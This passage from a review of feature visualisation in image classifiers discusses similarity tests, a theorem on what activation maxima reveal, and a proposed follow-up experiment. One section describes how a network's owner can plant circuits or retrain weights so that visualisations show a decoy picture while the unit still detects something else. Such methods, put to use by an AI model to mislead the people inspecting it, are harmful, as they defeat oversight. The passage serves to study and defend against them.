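Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{visualisation}}$ the average between visualisations and photographs of the same class. If these were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of another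 class do.

A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes with ten visualisations each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. The score was close to 0 over roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their result is strong evidence that the visualisations are unusual inputs, but it does not fully support that conclusion. One purpose of synthesis is to leave out things that only appear alongside the object. A visualisation of a boat without water would activate fewer water detectors than photographs of boats do, which would lower its score even if the omission were correct. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level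 features may differ, but they expect a good visualisation's activations to match those of natural images in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex patterns.

In *Prototype Generation* (2023), Tagade and Rumbelow disputed the claim that synthetic images must take an unnatural route through the network. They argued that a stricter form of feature visualisation can produce natural activation paths, and supported this by measuring how similar the internal activations of their images were to those of photographs.

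Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, and Geirhos and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. An image generator given only the class name could produce a realistic picture that scores close to 1 without using any information from the classifier. VITAL's loss includes a term for matching the activations of photographs, so a high score would partly show that this optimisation had succeeded. The test is most useful for methods that neither copy photographs nor optimise the similarity it measures.

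### What can a maximum prove?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could conclude from a perfect visualisation. Specifically, they asked whether a user who knows the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and both activation values, can predict the unit's activation for any other image.

A one-dimensional example shows why this may be impossible. Let the input $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the activation is lowest, 0, at $x=0$ and highest, 1, at $x=1$. One function stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1. Another rises steadily to 1 by $x=0.5$ and then stays there. At $x=0.5$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, but a user could have received the same visualisation for both, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. A user who guessed 0.5 without looking at the visualisation would do just as well.

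Geirhos and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks in general and for functions that only rise. For every such function, another has the same extremes, and no prediction method is guaranteed to beat the halfway guess on both. Even predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum can't be guaranteed. Guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

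No remedy for saturation can avoid this theorem, because it already assumes that the optimisation has found the true maximum and minimum. But its conclusions depend on the limits placed on the image. Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel vary between 0 and 1. For a linear function $w\cdot x+b$, the image that gives the maximum then has a value of 1 at every pixel with a positive weight and 0 at every pixel with a negative weight, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

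Now require the image to have a fixed length $\rho$, the constraint that Erhan and colleagues used, and let pixel values be positive or negative. The maximum becomes

$$x_{\max} = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

which shows the relative size of every weight. The difference between the highest and lowest activations is $2\rho\|w\|$, and their average is $b$, so the user can recover the whole function. A constraint can therefore make a visualisation more informative as well as better looking. In a deep network this argument applies only within a region where the unit is linear.

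Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem is compatible with people doing better than chance in the human experiments. People's guesses may suit the particular units tested, while other possible functions with the same extremes would mislead them. The theorem's practical importance remains unclear because, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how often training produces these misleading functions.

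They also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they measured the angle between successive gradients at the start of an ascent. Units with smaller angles, which suggest a more nearly linear response, tended to have higher scores in the human experiment, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A measure of the whole path's straightness showed no such relation. They call the evidence preliminary, but the early angles are easy to record and could help identify units whose visualisations should be treated with more caution.

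### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

A network's owner can make a visualisation misleading on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 so that one output unit responded to photographs of feathers but produced a donut when visualised. The circuit contains a detector $E$, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from an ascent run. If $D$ is the response to donuts, $F$ the response to feathers and $k$ a large constant, the new unit's output is

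$$A = \max(0,\;D-kE) + \max(0,\;F+kE-k)$$

With $k=100$, $D=8$ and $F=5$, a photograph makes the first term 0 and the second 5, so the unit's output signals feathers. During gradient ascent, the first term is 8 and the second is 0, so the optimisation follows the donut gradient. The detector classified 99.49 per cent of new images correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit such a circuit, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

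Their second method needed no detector. They added units that were inactive for photographs but became active above the range of natural activations, which visualisations usually exceed by a wide margin. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then produced almost identical visualisations, while accuracy did not change. An activation far above that of any photograph therefore shows that the optimisation succeeded, but it can also be a sign that the ascent has entered a region irrelevant to ordinary inputs.

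Both methods add parts to the network that an inspector could find. Gradient Slingshots, by Bareeva and colleagues, instead retrains the weights and leaves the architecture unchanged. Broadly, the retraining aims to change how the network responds to the artificial images that an ascent run is likely to pass through, so that the run ends near a chosen picture. It also aims to keep the activations for photographs close to their original values.

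In the Dalmatian experiment, the version that preserved most of the network's behaviour lost one percentage point of accuracy and still distinguished wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. In a weapon detector based on CLIP, Bareeva and colleagues made the visualisation of a rifle feature look like a penguin. The detector then recognised 98.2 per cent of other weapons, down from 99.3 per cent. Among 16 networks trained on another dataset, the smallest lost about 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5.

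Such manipulation requires access to the weights and some knowledge of how the ascent will start. That it can be done does not show that the same thing happens in ordinary training. Bareeva and colleagues propose comparing the visualisation with the photographs that activate the unit most. After the manipulation, the rifle feature still responded most strongly to rifles, with no penguins among its top 100 images. This check needs suitable photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have also manipulated which photographs activate a unit most.

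Defenders of feature visualisation have long recommended using it with other methods. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is useful for exploring a network, but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. On this view, if the visualisation for the class "boat" shows water, that is a reason to test the network on photographs of boats without water, and the result of that test is the evidence for whether the network relies on water.

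### Did any of these tests vary the objective?

None of the human experiments on synthetic and natural references compared maximising a probability with maximising a logit or log-odds. In both of their studies, Zimmermann and colleagues maximised the average activation of a hidden channel, which has no softmax. They tracked gradient length in the 2023 study, but only to decide when to stop the optimisation. Geirhos and colleagues visualised class outputs before the softmax, so softmax saturation cannot explain the unusual activations they found. Bareeva and colleagues tried several ways of representing and optimising the image, and used a softmax output in a two-dimensional demonstration, but did not compare objectives or measure saturation.

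The occlusion task could fill this gap with few changes. One group would see class images made by maximising the probability, a second would see images made by maximising the log-odds, and a control group would see none. The study would need about 1,300 independent answers in each of the first two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 67 to 72 per cent correct, compared with 900 per group in the original experiment.
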